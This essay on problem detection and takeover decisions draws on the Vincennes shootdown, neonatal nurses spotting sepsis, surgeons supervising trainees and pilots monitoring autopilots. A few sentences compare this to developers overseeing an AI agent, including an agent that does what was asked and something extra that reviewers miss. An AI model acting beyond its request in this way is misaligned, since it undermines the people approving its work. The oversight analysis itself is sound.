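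Soon afterwards, an officer who had watched the aircraft climb jumped up and told the captain that it was possibly an airliner. The captain raised a hand to show that he had heard. He had told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The height reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when people began to report that it was descending. He turned the firing key about 20 seconds later.

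### Where the descent came from

Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates whenever there was a gap on the network. Fogarty suggests that he may have read out only the range, which others took for height, or confused the two numbers on his display. This is plausible because at one point the aircraft was 12 miles away and at 12,370 feet, so someone who took "twelve, eleven, ten" to mean thousands of feet would have thought it was diving.

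The other, psychological explanation came from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the inquiry after its hearings had closed. They proposed that the coordinator's mind had rejected data that did not fit an attack. Fogarty adopted their term, "scenario fulfillment", for an unconscious attempt to make the evidence match a story the person already believes. This would explain why the coordinator carried on after he queried the transponder again and got a reply that did not match an F-14. But they made the diagnosis after the fact from one incident, and it would fit almost any mistake that favoured the story.

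*H-020-1* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the US Navy's historical branch, gives a third explanation. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by another American ship, USS Sides. 4474 passed to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, the captain asked about 4474 and got an answer that described the jet rather than the airliner.

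Fogarty had ruled out such a mix-up because he found that no two aircraft shared the airliner's number at the time. But his timeline partly supports Cox. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later gave for the airliner. The system deleted that track 40 seconds afterwards, before the worst of the descent reports, so a mix-up cannot easily explain all of them.

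The two explanations call for different remedies. A better numbering system would be the remedy if a recycled number caused the error, but if the coordinator saw what he expected, the remedy has to include someone who checks. In either case, the correct height was on a small display directly in front of the captain's chief air-warfare adviser, who passed on the report of a descent without looking at the display. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and these were people he had worked with and trusted. The ship's large screens could not show height, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended a way to mark contacts on them as ascending or descending.

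### How the story absorbed the evidence against it

The crew's belief that the aircraft was hostile lasted much longer than the mistaken impression that it was descending, which lasted less than half a minute. The belief persisted despite several facts that should have weakened it. The ship detected no fighter radar, but F-14s can fly with their radar off. The aircraft was transmitting on Mode III, but so did Iranian military aircraft. It was on a civil air route, but an attacker might hide in one. It was also climbing, which everyone who looked could see for several minutes.

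Each of these replies is sound. In an endorsement attached to Fogarty's report, Crowe used several of them to argue that the crew's errors had not been critical, because no single item could have shown that the aircraft was not hostile. But the crew, like the captain with the clothes chute, needed a separate excuse for each item. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of F-14s on an attack run would keep their radar off, half would use a civil route and a fifth would be climbing at this stage. If these features are independent, only one attack in 20 would show all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2), whereas almost every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai would. A clever attacker might choose such features together, which would make the combination less rare.

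The standing orders made intent harder to judge by warning that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. Normal behaviour therefore couldn't show that an aircraft was harmless, so an airliner could do almost nothing to look innocent except answer the radio or turn away.

Its pilot did neither, and the crew treated his silence as a sign of hostility. The Vincennes had broadcast warnings on a military distress frequency and an international one. A briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so the crew could not use silence there to tell them apart. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which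 aircraft they were meant for. This silence was a much poorer cue than the silence in the Exocet incident, because the pilot had no particular reason to speak.

Changes of speed and course misled the crew in a similar way. The aircraft really was speeding up, from 232 knots at 2,500 feet to 385 at missile launch, but airliners do that as they climb. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and cruises at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s had flown at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft. A speed of 385 knots is weak evidence for either an airliner or an F-14, and "increasing speed" is weaker still unless someone checks how fast an airliner would be going by that point in its climb.

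The reported turn is harder to explain. The captain's adviser recalled that, after the captain ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with missile-guidance radar, it seemed to veer towards another American ship. An attacker might well react to the radar, but on Fogarty's timeline the pilot had nothing to react to. One operator pressed the button to request the radar more than 20 times without success because a colleague had not completed the authorisation, and the system assigned a radar to the aircraft only after the captain had turned the firing key. Airliners also do not normally carry equipment that would have detected it.

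### The ship that read the track differently

USS Sides was about 18 miles away and saw the same aircraft. Its crew locked a missile radar on to it and got no reaction. Cox explains that a military pilot would probably have had a warning receiver and responded. Such a test is useful when an aircraft's purpose is unclear, because an attacker and an airliner would respond differently. The crew could also see that the aircraft was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals. Two of them judged it to be a civilian flight. One witness remembered people in the ship's combat information centre shouting that it was a commercial aircraft.

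According to Cox, the captain of the Sides concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty records only that the captain considered it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. He had less reason to fear it than the crew of the Vincennes did, and he was not in a gun battle. Still, he used the evidence that they had explained away: an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and the behaviour of earlier flights.

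He didn't tell the Vincennes because, Cox writes, he assumed its more powerful radar gave it a better picture. The Vincennes's crew therefore heard no objection from the ship best placed to make one, and an officer there who reasoned like the officer in the Exocet incident could have taken the silence for agreement. Agreement aboard the Vincennes was no better as evidence. Three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

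The admiral in charge of the task force was in the position of an overseer. He was on his flagship in Bahrain when the captain of the Vincennes told him that an F-14 was approaching and asked him to agree to the attack. He agreed on the condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so everything he knew about the aircraft came from the ship. Cox adds that when the admiral let the ship open fire on the gunboats, he also didn't know it had entered Iranian waters.

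The crew's version kept circulating after the airliner crashed. About nine and a half hours after the crash, the Vincennes again reported a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots and a Mode II code. In his first public statements, Crowe said that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air route. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation found all three claims wrong.

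The ship's air control supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. Fogarty matched this figure to the tapes and found that it was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea.

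## Nurses and surgeons: taking over from a trainee

A hospital supervisor can usually question the trainee and examine the patient, whereas the crew of the Vincennes never got an answer from the pilot they were watching. But the supervisor needs a reason to look more closely, and the trainee's account may not provide one, because a trainee who has misread the situation will describe it calmly and honestly.

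An experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit, which looks after premature and sick newborn babies, was training a new nurse who had nearly finished her orientation and was doing most of the work. Near the end of a shift, the supervisor walked past an incubator and noticed the baby inside. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked for a blood sample. When the supervisor asked how he was doing, the trainee said he seemed rather sleepy. The supervisor went straight to the doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

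The trainee had the same data as her supervisor. She had noticed that the baby's temperature was dropping, as it had over four readings, but she had only turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the baby was getting cold, whereas her supervisor thought he was getting ill. Extra heat is the right response when a baby is only cold, but it can mask a sign of illness. If it had brought his temperature back to normal, the next reading would have looked reassuring while the infection spread.

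### Cues the textbooks left out

The incident comes from interviews that Crandall and Calderwood (1989) held with 19 neonatal nurses, using the critical decision method. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) later analysed the cues. Of the 70 cues that the nurses used to recognise infection, 25 were absent from the medical literature of the time. The nurses therefore knew things that a new colleague could not have looked up, although some of the 25 cues may have been absent because they don't work.

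*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) covers a different disease, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel dies. It affects between 1% and 7.7% of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. The early signs include a swelling belly and undigested milk in the stomach, but nearly every baby on the unit shows some of these signs at some point, usually because the digestive system is immature.

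Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones. She asked each for a case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, then one in which they had wrongly suspected it, then one they had missed. Asking for all three is a good way to counter interviewees' tendency to pick their successes. But her published table combines all the cases, so readers cannot see which cues were more common in the false alarms.

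The table shows how often nurses mentioned each cue at each level of concern. Militello divided the cases into 117 stages, starting a new one whenever a nurse's assessment changed, and rated the nurse's concern at each stage from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. Nurses mentioned a growing belly at 29% of level 1 stages, about 45% of those at levels 2 and 3, and 19% of those at level 4. They mentioned pauses in breathing or a slowing heart, which suggest infection, at 35% of level 2 stages and 58% of level 3 stages. So as nurses grew more worried, they increasingly considered the whole baby rather than the belly alone.

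From the interviews, Militello drew three rules for when to act:

- After one or two early signs in the gut, the nurse begins to suspect the disease and watches for more.
- If there are two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop the baby's feeds and investigate.
- If there is any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly or visible blood in the stool, she calls the doctor at once.

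The rule that combines gut signs with signs of infection makes sense mathematically. Suppose 5% of babies have the disease, and a swollen belly appears in 60% of those with it and 20% of those without it (the last two figures are invented). A baby with a swollen belly then has about a 14% chance of having the disease. If pauses in breathing are as common as swelling within each group, and independent of it, a baby with both signs has a 32% chance. But undigested milk might add almost nothing, because an immature gut can cause both the milk and the swelling. A new cue is most useful when the harmless explanation for the previous cue would not also explain the new one.

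Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the others. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn these strategies. That would fit the sepsis case, where the trainee was still in orientation. But the comparison group had only five nurses, so the study could reveal only large differences.

### Do discrepancies simply add up?

The supervisor may have spotted the sepsis by adding up the signs until they passed a threshold. Cowan (1986) gave the fullest version of this explanation. In his model, the signs are gaps between what a person sees and what they want, and once enough have built up, the person decides whether they amount to a problem. He did not base the model on studies of real incidents.

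Klein and colleagues, who reject the theory, think that Cowan left out the hardest part by assuming that people recognise a discrepancy when they see one. The trainee could probably see that the baby's skin was mottled, but she had no other explanation of his condition that would have made the mottling important. A person must already have some idea of what a sign might mean to treat it as a symptom.

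They also think the important gap is between what people see and what they expect, rather than what they want. Both nurses wanted the baby to be warm. The trainee noticed that he wasn't and did something about it, but she lacked the expectation that a healthy baby's temperature would not keep falling.

The order of events in the sepsis case also counts against Cowan. The supervisor was already concerned when she first saw the baby, so she looked at the chart and asked the trainee how the baby was. Most of the evidence that was supposed to produce her concern therefore came after it.

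Klein and colleagues explain this with their data/frame model. A frame is a person's current explanation of events, such as "this baby is cold". People build frames from data, but a frame also determines which data seem relevant and what they look for next. When a fact doesn't fit the frame, they can add it to the frame, explain it away, compare the frame with another or replace the frame. Problem detection is the point when they begin to doubt the frame.

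Sometimes a person comes to doubt a frame because one fact plainly contradicts it. In a naval exercise, a cruiser's commander was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft. He took six approaching planes for the leading group and sent fighters to meet them. Then more than 30 aircraft appeared from another direction, and he realised that the six had been a decoy. Nobody needed expertise to see the main raid, but by then it was too close for the cruiser to intercept it at a safe distance.

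Small discrepancies can also build up, as Cowan thought. But Klein and colleagues expect the effect to be uneven, because someone who has let several pass has probably explained each one away and grown more attached to the frame. That person may seem less and less worried until the frame suddenly collapses. At other times, as in the sepsis case, an expert sees what a single faint cue implies.

Militello's rules suggest that both sides are partly right. Her nurses count signs and become more concerned as the signs build up. But they give some signs more weight than others, and they know which to look for next because they already have the disease in mind. A model that counted discrepancies without this knowledge would raise the alarm over nearly every baby on the unit.

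The data/frame account also has a weakness. Klein and colleagues suggest that noticing a subtle cue and reinterpreting the situation may be the same mental act. If so, saying that the supervisor noticed the mottled skin because she had reinterpreted the baby's condition explains little. To predict who will notice a cue, a researcher would have to find out beforehand which explanations each person can think of, perhaps by asking them what else could make a baby's temperature fall.

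### From a fault to a reading on a chart

People rarely see a fault directly. They notice its symptoms through what Klein and colleagues call sensors, which include a nurse's eyes as well as thermometers and computer displays. In the sepsis case, the fault was the infection, and its symptoms included poor colour and a falling temperature. The supervisor saw the colour herself but learned about the temperature from the chart.

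A sensor may be missing where it is needed, too insensitive, too slow to update or too much effort to check. A colleague can also be a poor sensor. If a colleague or an automatic system detects early signs of trouble and does not announce them, a slow decline can look like a sudden emergency to everyone else. The trainee nearly caused this when she dealt with the falling temperature without mentioning it.

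Another neonatal nurse was right to distrust a sensor. A large newborn arrived on her unit pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. Large babies are particularly prone to it. A test strip put the level between 45 and 90, and only a level below 45 would have been critical. The nurse repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were faulty or she had washed off the blood incorrectly. Eventually she asked a laboratory worker on the unit to run a proper test, which showed a level of 25.

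This nurse explained away the objective evidence as firmly as the Vincennes crew had, so explaining away evidence is not always a mistake. Several signs in the baby supported her belief, and she asked for a test that could have proved her wrong. Repeating the strip test was much less useful, because a bad batch of strips or a mistake in her technique could have given the same wrong result every time.

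A nurse may also identify a problem correctly but be unable to act on it. One was looking after a baby born about 15 weeks early when she noticed fine tremors on one side of his body. She thought they were seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger, and his oxygen level fell each time they occurred. He was also moving his tongue as if he were sucking, although babies that premature do not normally have a sucking reflex. She did not persuade a doctor to order tests until the third night. The tests found a severe bleed, and the baby recovered after treatment.

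### Experience, stance and fixation

Klein and colleagues say that whether someone notices a subtle problem depends mainly on experience, attention and stance. Experience teaches people what is typical and how the equipment can mislead them. Stance is a person's general attitude to the situation, ranging from denial that anything could go wrong to panic at every fluctuation. In about half of the neonatal cases, the nurse was already watching for trouble. Skilled weather forecasters similarly begin a shift by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching, while less skilled ones just try to make the best forecast.

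Both affect what people pay attention to, and people can miss something right in front of them if they aren't expecting it. The trainee was recording the baby's temperature, as her job required, while her supervisor was looking for babies who were getting ill.

Experience can also make people slower to change their minds. De Keyser and Woods (1993) studied operators in places such as nuclear power plants and steel mills, and described a pattern called fixation, in which operators form an interpretation that is correct, or at least reasonable on the early evidence, and keep it after the evidence changes. Experts may be especially prone to fixation because they know so many ways to explain an odd reading. Feltovich and colleagues (2001) found that specialists in children's heart disease similarly protected a mistaken diagnosis.

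People who arrive late often spot the problem because they never held the original interpretation. In the sepsis case, the supervisor's greater experience may therefore be only part of the explanation. She also came to the incubator fresh and saw all four temperatures at once, whereas the trainee had seen them one at a time and responded along the way. An experiment could separate the effect of experience from that of a fresh view by showing the complete chart to other trainees who had not been caring for the baby.

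Klein and colleagues propose an experiment on fixation. They predict that decisive evidence will have less effect on people who have already explained away a series of minor oddities. They also predict that people who are given a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who assess it themselves. If they are right, someone who follows an AI agent through its progress reports is at a disadvantage even when every report is accurate.

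These are still hypotheses. Klein and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier research, but conducted only eight new interviews with firefighters and surgeons. They reviewed the incidents qualitatively, without coding them or counting how often each pattern occurred. They also concentrated on subtle cases, where a simple count of discrepancies is least likely to work. They write that no case fitted Cowan's account, but they also describe people who became concerned after seeing several different anomalies, which they accept is consistent with it. The review gives good reason to think Cowan's model is incomplete, but it cannot show how often the model is right.

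### When to give up on keyhole surgery

The surgeons in the review were deciding whether to switch methods, not whether to take over from a person. In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long, thin instruments. The main danger is mistaking one structure for another, because the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, without damaging the main bile duct nearby. If the anatomy is unclear, the surgeon can convert to open surgery by making a large cut and continuing by hand.

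Dominguez, Flach and colleagues (2004), in *The Conversion Decision in Laparoscopic Surgery*, studied how surgeons make this decision by showing them videotapes of real operations and asking them to think aloud. The surgeons talked about cues and rules, but also about what they expected to happen next and how comfortable they felt. As in a simulation, every surgeon saw the same operation, but they could not move the camera for a better view.

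One surgeon told Klein and colleagues that he would convert to open surgery if he had not positively identified the cystic duct within another five minutes. A wildland firefighter described setting himself an imaginary egg timer for the same purpose. The surgeon's rule specifies what he needs to see as well as a time limit, so he can treat failure to find the duct as the cue instead of waiting for bleeding or other signs of damage. The deadline also stops him from repeatedly giving himself one more minute.

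Converting from keyhole to open surgery gives the surgeon better information. Surgeons in the review complained that they could not feel the tissue through keyhole instruments. In open surgery they can handle it and see it directly with both eyes. A developer who stops an AI agent to read the files similarly accepts slower work in exchange for a closer look.

But a fallback that people rarely use may be less safe than it seems, because they get less practice at it. In *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy After a Quarter of a Century*, Lengyel, Azagury and colleagues reviewed 1,193 gallbladder removals at one institution between 2002 and 2009. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 70 of them, or about 6%. The researchers warn that surgeons now have less experience of the open operation, so it is no longer as safe as it once was. The risk of continuing laparoscopically therefore has to be higher before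 converting is worthwhile.

### Keeping control from the other side of the table

In a teaching hospital, a senior surgeon often stands across the table while a trainee operates. For *Operating from the Other Side of the Table*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons at four hospitals and observed five in the operating theatre. The surgeons wanted to feel in control of the operation however much of it they were doing themselves. They often negotiated with the trainee over who should operate at critical moments, when a surgeon working alone would slow down and concentrate.

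Supervising surgeons have many options between watching and taking over. They can give an instruction, guide the trainee's hand, or do one difficult step and hand the instruments back. A trainee who follows instructions well may keep the instruments longer, because the surgeon can correct the operation without taking over. The surgeon therefore has reason to consider how the trainee responds to correction as well as how skilled the trainee is.

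Chen, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Resident Autonomy in the Operating Room*, interviewed 43 expert surgical teachers at 21 US institutions about how they grant trainees independence. Most described a three-phase process in which they monitor the trainee's performance for "red flags", assess whether they can trust the trainee with the next step, and then decide how much independence to allow. In this account, a red flag leads to an assessment rather than directly to a takeover. The real process may be less orderly than interviewees described, since a surgeon who grabs an instrument to prevent a bad cut has no time for a separate assessment.

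Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, watched teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours, then interviewed 36 people in depth using video scenes. In deciding how far to trust a trainee, supervisors considered knowledge and skill, but also whether the trainee was truthful, conscientious and aware of their own limits. A less skilled trainee who knows when to ask for help may be safer to leave alone than a more skilled one who doesn't.

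Supervisors cannot directly observe whether trainees are truthful or self-aware, and Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors relied on how trainees spoke. This is reasonable when the supervisor has not seen the patient, but it means that the trainee being assessed is also the main source of evidence. A fluent trainee can sound more trustworthy than a careful one who speaks badly. The supervising nurse was in a better position because she had looked at the baby before she asked about him.

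### Signs in the patient and signs in the trainee

*Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education* (Ealing, Whereat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 studies covering 1,592 surgeons and trainees. A surgeon in one of the studies said, "any wrong move, and I take the case from them". One trainee said that surgeons take over from anyone who is a bit too slow or does not do exactly what the surgeon had in mind. Another trainee explained every action aloud and found that surgeons then let them do more of the operation and gave them more time to struggle.

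Godfrey and colleagues (2021), in *Instructional methods of attendings as exhibited during intraoperative takeovers*, used video rather than memory to study 25 keyhole hernia repairs by two fifth-year trainees under five supervising surgeons. The supervisors took over at some point in 72% of the operations, most often because the trainee was struggling to make progress, but also when the anatomy was unclear.

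The table below sorts the cues from these studies by where they come from. The last column gives possible ways for each to mislead.

| Source | Cue | Why a surgeon might take over | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Unclear anatomy | The trainee could cut the wrong structure | The surgeon may not see it any better |
| Patient | An unexpected finding | The trainee prepared for a different operation | The trainee may know how to adapt |
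| Trainee's actions | Lack of progress | The trainee may not know what to do next | The trainee may be solving the problem safely |
| Trainee's actions | A wrong move | The next one could cause harm | It may only differ from the surgeon's own technique |
| Trainee's actions | Not following an instruction | The surgeon can no longer guide the operation by talking | The instruction may have been unclear |
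| Trainee's speech | No explanation of decisions | The surgeon cannot tell what the trainee is planning | The trainee may be concentrating |
| Trainee's speech | Great confidence | The trainee may not recognise danger | The trainee may be confident for good reason |

Hesitation is especially hard to interpret. Ealing and colleagues found that trainees kept a surgeon's trust when they operated efficiently, but also when they slowed down for important steps and voiced their concerns. A pause before a dangerous cut may show good judgement, while one during routine stitching may suggest that the trainee is lost. Surgeons therefore need to know which steps are difficult in order to interpret a trainee's speed.

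Cues from the patient have the advantage of not depending on the trainee's manner. Left-handed trainees in the review had difficulty keeping a surgeon's trust while they adjusted to right-handed instruments, although clumsiness with a tool shows little about a person's judgement. Some surgeons also admitted to favouring male trainees, and one said that men tend to be overconfident and women tend to lack confidence. Given such a difference, a surgeon who treats confidence as a sign of ability would take over from women more often than from equally skilled men. However, Ealing and colleagues cite one study that found women had less independence in the operating theatre and others that found no significant difference.

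Cues from the trainee usually come earlier than cues from the patient. By the time a patient is bleeding, the mistake has already happened, but if a trainee names the wrong duct, the surgeon may still be able to prevent it. It therefore helps to have trainees explain each step aloud, so the surgeon can check their expectations against the anatomy. This helps much less if the surgeon listens only for fluency, because trainees can learn that talking gets them more time with the instruments.

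Nearly all of this evidence concerns what surgeons and trainees think happens. More than 90% of the studies in the review used interviews or focus groups, and 62% came from the United States. The studies also varied in quality; Ealing and colleagues gave the one by Moulton and colleagues 7 out of 10 on a standard checklist for qualitative research, and the one by Chen and colleagues 4. Neither interviews nor video can show how many takeovers prevented harm, because nobody knows what the trainee would have done next.

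### Takeovers that have nothing to do with error

Surgeons also take over when the trainee has done nothing wrong. In the hernia operations, some supervisors did so to demonstrate a skill. Godfrey and colleagues found that takeovers were no more frequent in difficult cases or with the less skilled of the two trainees, and did not become rarer over a two-month placement. Some supervisors took over more often than others, which suggests that personal habit matters. With only two trainees, both near the end of their training, the study could easily have missed an effect of skill.

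Ealing and colleagues describe several outside pressures that reduce what trainees are allowed to do:

- **Time.** Anaesthetists and nurses press surgeons to finish the list, particularly towards the end of the day.
- **Money.** Some surgeons earn more if they operate on more patients. One said that slowing down to teach could mean two operations a day instead of three, and a smaller bonus.
- **Legal risk.** Surgeons worry about complaints and lawsuits, and supervision rules may require them to be at the table throughout.
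- **The patient's wishes.** Many patients expect the senior surgeon to operate, and a patient who is awake can see who is holding the instruments.

The surgeon's own ability also affects the decision. One surgeon had let trainees do more over the years, mainly because the surgeon had become better at getting them out of trouble. This is a sound reason to wait, since a mistake does less harm when the surgeon can repair it. Two surgeons watching the same trainee make slow progress can therefore agree about the risk of a mistake but disagree about whether to take over.

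A needless takeover deprives the trainee of practice. Trainees in the review said they learned most when surgeons let them struggle safely, and one described gaining confidence from surgeons who did not step in at the first difficulty. This lost practice makes a false alarm more harmful, but the current patient bears the risk of waiting, while the trainee and future patients benefit. *Clinical Oversight* (2007) notes that concern about safety had led hospitals to supervise trainees much more closely, although nobody knew how this affected patients or training.

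Hospitals could learn more from takeovers if surgeons agreed beforehand on what should trigger one. *Surgical Results of Phacoemulsification Performed by Residents*, a study of cataract surgery at a teaching hospital, notes that earlier research rarely reported how often supervisors took over. The hospital set definite criteria for takeovers and recorded results as operations took place, first for 226 operations and eventually for 1,409 over nearly 16 years. With fixed criteria, a fall in takeovers is better evidence that trainees are improving, because it is less likely to result from supervisors becoming more patient.

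## Pilots and drivers: supervising automatic flight and driving systems

Unlike a surgeon supervising a trainee, a pilot can't ask an autopilot what it is about to do. The autopilot acts continuously and displays its settings but doesn't explain them. Airline pilots fly by hand mainly at take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight, they enter targets, such as a height, speed or route, and check that the aircraft follows them.

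*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask about automatic flight systems, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with an instruction, so the same control can have different effects in different modes. Near Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. A three-degree approach at normal landing speed loses only about 700 feet a minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

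The crew made a mode error, meaning they gave an instruction suited to one mode while the automation was in another. Mode confusion is the broader problem of losing track of which mode is active. It can happen even to pilots who have not touched the controls, because the automation also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target height.

The result is often an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and its displays give weak feedback. Crews seldom discover the misunderstanding from the displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, or through the height where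 it should have levelled off. By the time this failed expectation alerts them, the automation may have been doing the wrong thing for several minutes.

These conclusions rest on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. In one simulator study, researchers asked 20 airline pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power, and at that speed it would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only four said straight away that they would disconnect it.

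Later in the same flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign was that some markings disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A missing symbol is a poor warning for someone who isn't expecting to see that symbol. Experts in other fields have made good use of absences, including the officer who doubted the Exocet report, but he had a definite idea of what he should be hearing.

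### Taking over from a machine that is still flying

An autopilot can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco, the aircraft slowed and the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, which was hard to see on the displays. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, Olson writes, the force they needed on the controls caught them off guard, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. The crew needed to know how much force the autopilot was using to keep the wings level, much as the trainee nurse needed to ask why the baby required extra heat.

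In April 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya noticed a problem and acted, but did not remove the cause. The copilot had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The pilots pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up. They did not work out what was opposing them, and the design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

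In both cases, the way the crew took over lowered r in the takeover rule, the chance that taking over prevents the loss. In the first, the crew took full control without knowing what the autopilot had been counteracting. In the second, the crew started controlling the aircraft before stopping the automation from doing so.

### Approving a proposal without seeing the conflict

One way to prevent surprises is "management by consent", in which the automation proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well this works with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict, and the researchers also varied the time pressure and the display design.

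*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes goal conflicts and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break a rule or tell the crew to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in an unexpected way or does more or less than the pilot expects.

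Pilots often missed the conflicts and so failed to reject the proposals, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's 2000 report, which apparently draws on the same experiment, gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the height limits stored for the approach. The designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing in the opposite direction, so the old limits would no longer apply. But if air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, it still expects the crew to obey the old limits. A pilot who checks the computer will see the new runway there and has no reason to look for deleted limits.

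Olson attributes such misses to the way pilots check automated systems. They look at particular readings to confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments. Pilots are therefore fairly good at noticing that a requested change has not happened, because they are already looking at the reading that should have changed, but they can miss an extra change that appears elsewhere. Developers who approve an AI agent's proposals face a similar difficulty when the agent does what they asked and something else as well.

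The information pilots needed to detect one error was on a computer page full of similar-looking numbers. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened that page still missed the error.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect the problems. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. That is plausible, but dividing 30 pilots by experience leaves small groups, and Olson proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

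Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in automation. Pilots who trust the controller have less reason to question a clearance, but the effect of low trust in automation is surprising, because distrust ought to make a pilot more careful. Perhaps the distrustful pilots used automation less and so knew less about what it would do. If so, telling overseers to be more suspicious will not help much unless they also learn what to be suspicious of.

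The task may also have been easier in the experiment than on real flights. After several descents that each included a conflict, participants had reason to expect another, whereas an airline pilot may approve hundreds of sound proposals before seeing a bad one.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

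A captain who was learning to fly the 777 was at the controls. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a third pilot observed from behind. The plane was too high, so the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the altitude set on the control panel was higher than the plane's, so the autopilot began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed.

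The trainee misunderstood how these systems worked together and did not realise that he had switched off automatic speed control. None of the three noticed the mode change. The trainee had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

The next table covers the rest of the descent. It draws on the report, the NTSB's board meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, and speeds and times from Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The observer's warnings come from Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*. The target speed was 137 knots. Lights beside the runway show two red and two white when an aircraft is on the correct path, and more red when it is too low.

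| Point in the descent | Cues available | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Speed 149 knots; descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute | The observer called "sink rate" several times |
| 500 feet, 34 seconds before impact | Thrust at idle; descending at 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 was right | Nobody made a 500-foot callout, and they continued |
| 200 feet | Speed 118 knots; four red lights | They realised they were low and slow but did not abandon the landing |
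| About 11 seconds before impact | A low-speed alert | No immediate action |
| About 100 feet, 7 or 8 seconds before impact | Speed 110 to 112 knots | The instructor called "speed" and added power |
| About 4 seconds before impact | The control column shook to warn of a stall | The aircraft could no longer climb away |

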